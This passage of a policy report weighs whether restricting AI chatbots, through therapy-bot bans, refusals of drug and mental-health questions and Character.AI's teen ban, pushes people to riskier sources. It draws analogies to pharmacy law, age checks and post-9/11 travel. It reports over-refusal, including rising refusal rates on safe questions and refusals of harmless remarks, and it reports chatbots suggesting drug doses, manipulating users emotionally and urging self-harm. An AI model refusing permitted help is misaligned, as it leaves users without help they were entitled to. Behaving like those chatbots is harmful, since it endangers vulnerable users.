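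Someone in Illinois who wanted to use Ash could therefore still talk to the panda or to ChatGPT. That person is now worse off if Ash was safer than the remaining options, but a notice from Ash is weak evidence of that. If the products are equally risky, the ban has neither displaced nor prevented harm from using them. It could still do some good by stopping companies from telling distressed people that a chatbot is a therapist, since people who believe that may put off finding a real one.

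Nicholas Jacobson, a psychologist at Dartmouth College who is developing a therapy chatbot, told Shastri he worries that the law may discourage careful developers, because Illinois offers them no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the bill on behalf of the social workers, thought it a "privileged position" to cite the shortage of therapists and offer people with serious problems a bot. Both could be right, and nearly everyone agrees that the apps on sale in 2025 fell short of what Jacobson was trying to build.

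By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Others chose narrower rules. Utah lets the chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, while New York requires them to detect when a user is heading toward self-harm and refer that person to crisis help, Quartz (2026) reports. California's legislature passed a bill to keep AI from practicing psychotherapy, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). A referral rule like New York's is less likely than a ban to cause harm by pushing users to riskier alternatives, because they can keep using the chatbot and are also referred to crisis help.

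### What a pharmacist would owe

Many critics of blanket refusals start from harm reduction, a public health approach that accepts that some people will use drugs and tries to make drug use less dangerous without insisting that they stop first. American pharmacy law contains a version of the same idea. Courts used to expect pharmacists only to fill the doctor's prescription, but over the past fifty years they have added duties to inform and protect the customer.

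In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacist overrode a computer alert that a customer was allergic to the type of painkiller her doctor had prescribed, and the customer had a reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with that information must warn the patient or the doctor. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when a customer uses them up unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chooses to give out drug information must make it complete and accurate.

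Sam Nelson's case resembles all three. He had told ChatGPT what he had taken, his messages over eighteen months showed a growing problem, and ChatGPT greatly weakened its warning by suggesting a dose after it. A chatbot held to a pharmacist's standard would have refused to suggest a dose but still given him the number for poison control. It would also have told him that the mixture could stop his breathing and that his nausea might already be a sign of danger.

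*Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, bases a similar distinction on the rules for doctors. American doctors may not prescribe heroin, but they may advise a patient who uses it on how to avoid an overdose. By analogy, a chatbot should explain how to test a drug for fentanyl but not how to make methamphetamine. Advice on doses is harder to judge, because the same figure can protect someone who would have taken more and encourage someone who would have taken none. The law also varies by state, so advice on taking psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, might support a legal therapy session in Oregon but a crime in Idaho.

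Pharmacy law gives only limited support for answering drug questions. These duties arose because a pharmacy was already serving a customer and, in *Cottam*, because CVS had volunteered information. A company whose chatbot refuses every drug question might therefore owe its users less than a company whose chatbot answers some of them badly. Holding chatbot companies to a pharmacist's standard could encourage them to refuse all drug questions, unless courts also held them responsible for harmful refusals.

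### Is there evidence that refusals drive people to worse sources?

The Petrie-Flom Center calls a blanket refusal "an abdication that drives patients toward less reliable sources" but offers no evidence that this happens. Research shows that young people often turn to friends and social media for information about drugs, especially when official sources only tell them to abstain. This helps identify the alternatives, but it can't show how many people turn to them after a chatbot refuses, or how many were already using them. Nobody had yet published measurements of how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go next, or whether they come to more harm.

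Supporters of harm reduction can point to better evidence from elsewhere, such as laws that made naloxone easier to get, which are associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths. But naloxone is a medicine that reverses an overdose, and its success doesn't show that information from a chatbot would also save lives. Poison centers and emergency departments also report seeing patients who acted on a chatbot's advice about drug interactions, according to the Petrie-Flom Center.

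More is known about mental health, though the samples are small. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 Americans who used AI models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while seeking support.

Both groups also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance. Both averages were close to neutral even though Tang and colleagues had collected the examples from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences. People rated the long-term effects of the refusals (4.07) as better than the short-term ones (3.49).

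In the interviews, people described very different outcomes. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing". He said he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. Another user came to see the refusal as a machine being cautious, yet "still felt like nobody could help me". A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which offered at least some guidance. A woman with a disability distrusted the national crisis line, 988, because she feared a call could bring police to her door. Without ChatGPT, she said, she would be "more alone and more sad".

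One person may have moved toward better care, one changed chatbots and at least one felt left with nothing. A calculation needs these categories, but six interviews with volunteers can't provide diversion shares. They are more useful for showing what the shares might depend on. The man who accepted the referral had a hospital nearby, whereas the woman who rejected it had reason to fear the service it recommended. The same message could therefore reduce harm where good crisis care is available and increase it where it isn't.

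Some of the refusals were also plain mistakes. One user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilizing and said it made the chatbot feel less safe to confide in. Such a refusal probably does no direct harm, but if people like him stop mentioning their troubles, a chatbot is less likely to detect when they are in danger.

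The professionals mostly favored referring people to human care because they did not trust a chatbot in a crisis, but they also saw a risk in turning people away. One thought a hopeless person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another understood why a chatbot would end the conversation when a user asks where to find methamphetamine, but in her own practice she would have asked what the person hoped to get from the drug.

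### What a better refusal contains

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tried to turn the methods of crisis counselors into a recipe for refusing. Their refusals have four parts:

1. A warm acknowledgment of the person, with a clear refusal.
2. One small step the person can take now, such as a calming exercise.
3. A suitable source of outside help, such as a helpline.
4. A short, hopeful closing.

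They put these instructions in a prompt for Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model, and tested the model on 500 dangerous requests about suicide, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. A larger AI model graded the responses. The average score rose from 72 to 92 out of 100, and the share of responses that mentioned outside help rose from 65% to 95%.

Part of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the prompt told the model to suggest outside help and the grader gave points for doing so. More importantly, Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of responses, not what happened to anyone who read them. The woman who feared that 988 would send the police might have found a response worse for including a helpline number, even though the grader would have scored it higher.

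The prompt also made the model refuse more often. On XSTest, its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 24.0% for safe questions and from 59.0% to 78.5% for unsafe ones. A company that adopted the prompt would give better refusals, but it would give them to more people, including some whose questions were safe to answer.

Training the recipe into the model produced a different problem. The trained version offered outside help almost every time, but often used the same crisis script whatever the person had written. It sometimes responded to victims or witnesses as if they were planning violence, urging them to reflect on the consequences. A frightened bystander who asks for help may be worse off with a moral lesson than with a flat refusal.

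### How much good was the chatbot doing?

A user who is refused loses at most the benefit the answer would have provided. Expert graders often rate chatbots' medical answers highly. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023), health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum with those given there by verified doctors, and preferred ChatGPT's about 79% of the time. On that evidence, someone who moves from a chatbot to even a well-run forum will usually get a worse answer.

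But good answers don't necessarily lead to good decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant searching the web.

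When the models worked alone, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did at least as well on both measures. People left out important symptoms, and the models gave a mix of good and bad suggestions that users could not tell apart. When two people described much the same signs of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

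If this result holds in real life, blocking those chatbots from answering questions about symptoms would have left the average user no worse off, since people did as well without them. In the formula, the harm per use of web search is about equal to h₀, so ΔH is close to zero no matter how many people the restriction blocks.

That conclusion may not hold more widely. The participants were reading about invented patients rather than dealing with their own symptoms. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the missing symptoms, which caused most of the problems. The control group could use the National Health Service's website, which is free and reliable. The trial also did not cover questions such as whether two particular drugs interact, where the user has less to leave out and the answer is easier to act on.

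Mental health support may be different. Shastri describes the first published randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, in which Jacobson's team at Dartmouth tested Therabot on people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully fewer symptoms than people who had not used it. Going without help is a realistic alternative for anyone on a long waiting list, so blocking a chatbot that works as well as Therabot would harm some people. But the researchers had written Therabot's training material, and a person monitored every conversation and stepped in when a response was harmful, so the trial can't show that Ash, Earkick or ChatGPT helps anyone.

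### What the other sources offer

The best evidence on alternatives is about web search. It comes from the Oxford control group and from Levine and Mehrotra (2021), who gave 5,000 Americans a written case and asked them for a diagnosis and a decision about where to seek care, both before and after an internet search. Searching raised the share with a correct diagnosis from about 50% to 54% but did not improve decisions about care. This suggests that, for many symptoms, people who give up after a refusal decide whether to see a doctor about as well as those who keep looking.

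Forums vary more, and they are slow. *Requests for Diagnoses of Sexually Transmitted Diseases on a Social Media Platform* (Nobles et al., 2019) found that most people who asked Reddit for a diagnosis got a reply, typically after about three hours. That wait may be acceptable for a rash but is far too long for an overdose. The study did not check whether the replies were right.

Another mainstream model may also refuse. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.5 27B, which anyone can download, refused about 91% of the dangerous requests when given only a basic prompt. To avoid refusals reliably, a user would have to find a version whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. That takes more effort and skill than a web search, which probably keeps the diversion share low. Users who make the effort may be the most determined, and they would reach the source most likely to give them a dose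 or a method without a warning.

Evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging but imperfect. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and later followed up with 380 of them. Callers were less intent on dying by the end of the call, and their hopelessness continued to ease over the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have improved anyway, and the callers who agreed to a follow-up may have been doing better than the rest.

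A clinician is the best source of help for most people who can reach one. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that mental health providers are in short supply nationwide, care is expensive, and even insured patients have uneven access. A refusal that ends with "see a professional" helps people who had not thought of it or had been putting it off, but not those who turned to a chatbot because they had already tried to see one.

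### When a question is a crisis

The evidence gives little reason to expect much harm from refusing ordinary information requests. Most people who ask about symptoms or medicines are in no immediate danger and can search the web, ask a pharmacist or wait until morning. The main exception is someone who is hiding drug use and can't easily ask a pharmacist or a relative, for whom a wrong guess about what is safe to combine could be fatal. To limit substitution harm, a company would do better to keep answering questions about dangerous combinations and the signs of an overdose than questions about minor symptoms, even though the drug questions sound more alarming.

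None of the randomized trials covered people in an acute crisis. Time matters most in such a crisis, so forums and appointments are too slow. The remaining options are emergency services, helplines and whoever is nearby.

An invented example shows how much then depends on whether people follow a referral. Suppose that when a chatbot answers people asking about an overdose in progress, 20 in every 1,000 come to serious harm. If it refuses and gives an emergency number instead, those who call come to harm at a rate of 5 per 1,000, and everyone else at a rate of 30. Let s be the share who call. The refusal breaks even when

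5s + 30(1 − s) = 20

so s is 40%. If more than 40% call, refusing saves lives. Now suppose that the chatbot's ordinary answer already urges people to call, and that this cuts the harm to 10 per 1,000. The refusal then has to persuade 80% of them to break even. Companies that add a helpline number to their refusals don't appear to have published how many people use it, so no outsider can tell which side of the line they are on.

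A request for a suicide method differs from the sister's question about whether her brother has taken too many pills, because the answer could cause a death rather than help prevent one. Refusing to give the method protects the person even if the referral fails, provided that an equally detailed answer isn't easy to find elsewhere. A chatbot can refuse the method and still keep talking, as several of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted. One suggested a "listening mode", in which the chatbot would admit that it was unreliable on the subject but let the person keep writing.

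## What happens when chatbots are closed to teenagers?

An age ban takes away the whole chatbot, including any character a teenager may have talked to every day for a year, whereas a user whose question is refused can still use the rest of the service. The best-known ban is Character.AI's. People use the site to chat with characters that other users have created, and it quickly attracted more than 20 million users, many of them young, according to The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026). In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s chat freely with any of the characters.

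### From lawsuits to bans

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, was the first person to sue the company. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that two Texas families also sued, alleging that a chatbot had told a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. By autumn 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children.

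On October 29 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, under-18s could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would gradually shrink. The company promised a new system for checking ages and later gave teenagers "Stories", in which they make choices as a structured plot unfolds.

Lawyers for the families welcomed the ban with reservations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman called it "a step in the right direction" and hoped there would be no more cases, while Garcia thought the age checks were meaningless until the company explained how they would work. Meetali Jain, who represents several of the families, told Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent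 on its characters.

OpenAI kept teenagers as users. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, it introduced parental controls. On August 18, 2026, it launched a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for children, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It judged the teen version an unacceptable risk, partly because the chatbot did not alert parents during some serious conversations about mental health (TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*). A teen version should displace less harm than a ban because it gives users less reason to leave, but it prevents harm only if its protections work.

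Lawmakers are considering both bans and parental controls. There were nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). A U.S. Senate bill from October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits and adjust privacy settings.

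### Where the excluded teenagers went

Nobody appears to have measured how many teenagers left Character.AI because of the ban, where they went or whether they came to more or less harm. The site still had about 12 million monthly users in October 2026, according to a Reuters figure cited in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Comparing that with the earlier 20 million reveals little about the ban's effect, because both figures include adults and may count users differently.

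Some teenagers may have stayed on Character.AI despite its ban on minors. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the site, notes that it was easy to sign up with a false age, though that was before the ban and its new age checks. A teenager who stays by posing as an adult could be at greater risk than before, because the company would no longer apply its protections for minors.

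The best evidence about those who did leave comes from journalists. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and small developers advertising to them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter alone, recruited his first 10,000 users mostly by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok personalities. He said the site now has 100,000 users and that they tend to be young, but the site never asked their ages.

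Some of these sites look more dangerous than the one the teenagers lost access to. Many ask visitors only to tick a box to confirm their age. The reporters found a popular character seeking a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter let users connect open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Seewa AI told users that their conversations were encrypted, but its developer could read all of them and see the intimate photographs users uploaded.

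These sites are also small. Seewa had nearly 400 users, and OpenCharacter's 100,000 would be less than 1% of Character.AI's monthly users even if they all came from there. The Bureau reports that other banned users went to large uncensored platforms, and some probably turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT. If most users who switched went to a large platform, its safety affects the total harm much more than Seewa's does.

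Character.AI wasn't safe to begin with, either. The Bureau had earlier found a character on it modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on six leading companion apps, including Character.AI, and found that 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. So switching to the small sites would add to the harm only if they were worse than Character.AI, which was already fairly harmful.

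A larger displacement may follow if Character.AI closes, because its adult users would then look for alternatives too. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and said it would close the platform if no buyer would keep it running (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)).

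### Distress after losing a chatbot

Some teenagers grieved when Character.AI banned users under 18. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," and another said the app was a comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reactions on a larger scale. The researchers collected about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 events in which a company withdrew or changed an AI companion. They used software to classify each one for signs of distress, then compared the two weeks after each event with the trend over the previous 90 days, adjusting for changes in three unrelated forums. After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed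 suicidal feelings by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before, about 2.2% would do so afterward.

The suicidal-expression result is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Even a clear rise would not show that anyone became more suicidal, because people who are upset about a change have more reason to post, and that alone can make the average post more distressed. Do and colleagues selected most of the events partly because users had complained about them, and they give no separate estimate for the under-18 ban. Still, reactions were worse when a company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. That suggests a company could reduce the harm of a ban without weakening it.

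Two weeks is also too short to detect most of the benefit a ban might bring. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, most of them probably by teenagers. One user could no longer get help from an app that had made a mental health problem easier to manage. But others described giving up sleep, schoolwork and friends for a chatbot, or having a panic attack when a site went down. A teenager like that might feel awful for two weeks after a ban and be much better off a year later. Some posts describe chatbots that continued sexual role-play after the user claimed to be underage. Several users wanted companies to block only the sexual content.

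### Age checks on pornography

We have to look at other age restrictions for a measured comparison. Since 2023, about half of US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in nearly all of these states, while its main rivals ignored the laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues, in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026, first circulated in 2025), used Google search data to study how people responded to state age-verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a synthetic control built from states without one. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than in the control. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. Many other reasonable choices of method gave similar results.

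Searches are an imperfect measure of use, however. Someone who loses a favorite site may search for a replacement once and then visit the replacement directly. Someone who already has a VPN doesn't need to search for one, and others may look one up but never install it. Google also reports searches as a share of all searches in a place, not as a number of people, and it infers the place from the user's connection. A Texan whose VPN is set to California is therefore not counted in the Texas figures. Lang and colleagues showed that searches for these sites closely tracked visits from 2020 to 2025, but that relationship may be weaker just after a law changes why people search.

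*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using records from about 550,000 Americans who agreed to let a research company track their browsing. The records include visits made through a VPN.

| | Change in searches (Lang and colleagues) | Change in time spent (Brown and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −54% |
| Sites that ignored the laws | +48% (largest site) | +21% (all such sites in the top 25) |
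| VPNs | +24% | Not measured directly |

The estimates from search data were about right for Pornhub, but they made the move to its rivals look more than twice as large as it was. They also revealed little about how much people used VPNs. Brown and colleagues estimate that, of the time people had spent on sites that complied, 59% stayed on those sites, mostly through VPNs, 21% moved to sites that ignored the laws, and 21% stopped (figures are rounded). They found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, which suggests that people go first to a large unrestricted site when one is available.

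These figures are a limited guide to teenagers and chatbots. The people tracked were all adults, the records miss private browsing, and most of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, but computers in homes with children showed a larger drop than those in homes without. A VPN also wouldn't get a teenager past Character.AI's ban, which depends on age rather than location. The teenager would have to fool the age check or borrow an adult's account.

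### Australia's social media ban

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, but most of the teenagers it covers seem to have ignored the ban.

Australia's online safety regulator surveyed more than 4,000 families and found that the share of teenagers using social media fell only from 86% to 81% in the first three months of the country's social media ban, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. A smaller study in *The BMJ* followed 408 adolescents in New South Wales and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using the platforms after three months (Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*). The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, surveyed 1,050 Australians aged 12 to 15. Fortune (2026) reported that more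 than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban could still get into at least one, and that about two-thirds of young users said the platforms had taken no action against existing accounts.

These surveys differ on how many teenagers the ban affected. By the regulator's figures, only about 6% of previous users had stopped, while the charity's figures imply that nearly 40% might have lost every account. Some of the gap could come from teenagers who lost an account but kept watching videos without one, which some platforms allow.

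Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tried to explain in *Why Bans Fail* why so few teenagers complied with the ban. About 27% of the 14- and 15-year-olds they surveyed in March and April 2026 were obeying it, and the overall rate was 6% in a follow-up survey in June, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. Teenagers said they would stop only if roughly two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. The law does not punish young people who break it.

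The Australian result may not carry over to chatbots, because teenagers stay on social media largely to be with their friends. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't depend on what classmates do, so a chatbot ban might start to work even if fewer than two-thirds of classmates comply. It is also easier to move alone to another chatbot than to another social network.

### What the dispute depends on

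Supporters argue that a ban can protect some children even if others get around it. If the riskiest service is also the most popular, closing it to minors may keep many of them from ever starting. Common Sense Media rates all the popular companion platforms "Unacceptable" for under-18s, as Robb notes in a presentation on AI companions, so it would not consider the others safe alternatives if one were closed to minors. The Molly Rose Foundation wants governments to include chatbots in any action on online safety instead of relying on limited measures such as a social media ban.

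Ambrose argues that bans and universal age checks cut children off from useful tools without properly addressing the risks. Ambrose prefers parental controls and an optional setting on a child's phone that tells apps the user is underage. The R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* goes further, warning that online restrictions may lead to more dangerous behavior.

A ban could deprive some teenagers of chatbots while failing to keep others out. In the worst case, cautious teenagers might obey and lose a harmless hobby, while those in most danger find another site. But the heaviest users may not switch if they are so attached to one character that they won't accept a substitute.

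Whether a ban reduces total harm depends partly on how many teenagers stop using chatbots for each one who switches to an alternative. Suppose everyone starts with the same risk and stopping removes it completely. If equal numbers stop and switch, as with the time spent on pornography sites, total harm stays the same when the alternatives are twice as dangerous as the original. If four stop for each one who switches, that threshold rises to five times as dangerous. But stopping may not remove all the risk, because some teenagers lose a source of comfort. If those who stop are left with half the original risk, and equal numbers stop and switch, the threshold falls from twice to one and a half times as dangerous.

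As with the overdose questions, it also matters whether the people most at risk are the most likely to switch. In an invented example, a ban shuts out 100,000 teenagers, and all the serious harm falls on 5,000 especially vulnerable ones. If they could stay on the original site, five of them would be seriously harmed each year. Switching to an alternative triples that risk, and giving up chatbots removes it.

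| Vulnerable teenagers who switch | Share of all excluded teenagers who switch | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, like everyone else | 20% | 3 |
| 33% | 20.7% | 5 (break-even) |
| 50% | 21.5% | 7.5 |

The overall share who switch barely changes, so a survey of ordinary teenagers could easily miss the difference.

Limited evidence suggests that attached users look for replacements. Do and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jaime Banks of 58 people who used Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many spoke of the loss as a death, and they often tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

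## Where have restrictions after an accident or scare moved harm elsewhere?

Displaced harm is easier to study for older restrictions than for limits on chatbots, because governments record deaths from road crashes, suicide and overdoses whether or not anyone suspects a link to a restriction. A study has to show both that a restriction pushed people toward an alternative and that more of them were harmed as a result. In the five cases below, the evidence that restrictions made people switch is usually much stronger than the evidence that switching increased harm.

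### Flying after September 11, 2001

Kuran and Sunstein suspected that the security measures after TWA Flight 800 had led travelers to drive instead of fly, but they did not estimate how many. Researchers had a larger case to study after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear immediately kept many Americans off planes, and about a year later airport delays again discouraged some of them from flying. Only the delays resulted from a restriction, so the effects of fear and delays need separate estimates.

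Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated the effect of fear after the September 11 attacks. Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Before the attacks, the miles they drove had been growing by 0.9% a year. Growth rose to about 3% over the next twelve months, then fell to 0.5%. It was strongest at first on rural interstates, which people use for long trips.

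Gigerenzer compared monthly fatal road crashes with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, adjusted for a slight rise in early 2001. Every month from October 2001 to September 2002 was above that baseline. In total, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than the baseline, or about 1,595 more deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer cautions that such a comparison can't rule out every other explanation.

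Other researchers agree that road deaths rose but disagree about how much and why. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan counted 1,018 more deaths than expected in the three months after the attacks, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Gigerenzer's figures imply about 336 for the last three months of 2001. Much of the gap probably comes from the baselines, since Sivak and Flannagan projected from trends in 2000 and 2001, while Gigerenzer used a five-year average.

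Sivak and Flannagan also found that local roads accounted for 45% of the increase in deaths. On rural interstates, people drove 4% more than expected, but deaths were only 1% higher. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths. Trips driven instead of flown seem unlikely to explain so many deaths on local roads, since they use those roads only at each end.

Stress may explain some of the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks. Alexander Rothman and colleagues at the University of Minnesota found an increase only in the Northeast, the region nearest the World Trade Center, where fatal crashes involving drugs or alcohol also rose sharply (the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*). But deaths also rose in many states far from New York, especially in the Midwest, and tended to rise more where people drove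 more. Stress and the switch from flying to driving probably both contributed, so only some of the 1,595 deaths Gigerenzer estimated were among people who would otherwise have flown.

People who avoid something frightening don't always choose a more dangerous alternative. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards also avoided trains for a while. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that highway traffic fell and fatal road accidents did not rise. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

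### What baggage screening added

Before the attacks, US airports screened about 5% of checked bags. A law signed in November 2001 required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. As a result, passengers at most airports had to take their luggage to a separate screening area before or after checking in.

Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, separated the effect of the inconvenience of screening from the effect of fear by comparing airports before and after they began screening, which they did on different dates. Kennedy Airport in New York started in late October 2002, for example, and Atlanta around the new year. They found that screening reduced the number of passengers starting a trip by about 6% overall and 9% at the 50 busiest airports. The fall was about 16% on trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving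 is easiest.

Passengers changing planes made a good control group, because they used the same airports and flights but had already checked their bags elsewhere. Their numbers did not fall, as they should have if a local slump or a new wave of fear had caused the decline among other passengers. Screening also had no measurable effect on ticket prices or the number of flights. This is strong evidence that screening drove people away from flying, the safer option.

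The estimate of deaths is much weaker. Blalock and colleagues calculated that screening cost the airlines 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, with an average of 2.7 boardings each. In separate work on the fear effect, in which they attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks, they had estimated that a million fewer boardings led to 15 more deaths on the road. They multiplied these figures:

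3.2 million × 2.7 × (15 / 1 million) ≈ 129

They call the figure of 15 deaths per million lost boardings a very rough approximation, and it is probably far too high. Newman and colleagues' child-seat calculation used a rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. At that rate, 15 deaths would require a billion miles of driving, or 1,000 miles for each lost boarding. The median trip in Blalock and colleagues' data covered only about 600 miles per boarding, so there would have been about 9 deaths per million lost boardings even if every lost passenger had driven the whole way alone. Many of those passengers must have stayed at home or shared a car. The figure of 15 may include deaths from stress.

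The figure of 3.2 million trips also seems to be based on screening being in force everywhere for the whole quarter. According to the paper's list, 33 of the 50 busiest airports started screening between November 19 and January 1. The number of people who died that quarter because screening made them drive was therefore more likely a few dozen at most than 129.

That toll could still matter if it continued quarter after quarter. Blalock and colleagues expected demand to recover as airports installed faster equipment, but they could not test this once every airport was screening bags, because they had no unscreened airports left for comparison. They also could not estimate how many bombings the screening prevented, so the net effect is unknown.

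### Warnings about antidepressants

In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants might make some children and teenagers suicidal. In October 2004 it ordered manufacturers to print the warning in a black box on every antidepressant's label, and it later extended the warning to young adults. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs, so this was a much milder restriction than a ban.

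The FDA acted on clinical trials rather than a single death. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that across 23 trials in young people, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behavior were 1.71 times as high on an antidepressant as on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but most trials had excluded patients who were already suicidal. In a publicly funded trial of teenagers with depression, 9.2% of those on fluoxetine (Prozac) had a suicidal event in the first twelve weeks, compared with 2.7% on a placebo.

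News stories made the danger sound simpler and more certain than it was. One headline read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examines what happened next, using the records of 11 US health plans. The study is an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterward. Its results are for late 2006, the second year after the boxed warning.

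| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings by psychotropic drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31% | +22% |
| 18–29 | −24% | +34% |
| 30–64 | −15% | +5% (could be chance) |

Psychotropic drugs, such as tranquilizers, act on the mind. Lu and colleagues used hospital-treated poisonings by these drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts, because hospitals did not reliably record whether an injury was deliberate. The increases came to about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people in that quarter. The number of suicides did not change.

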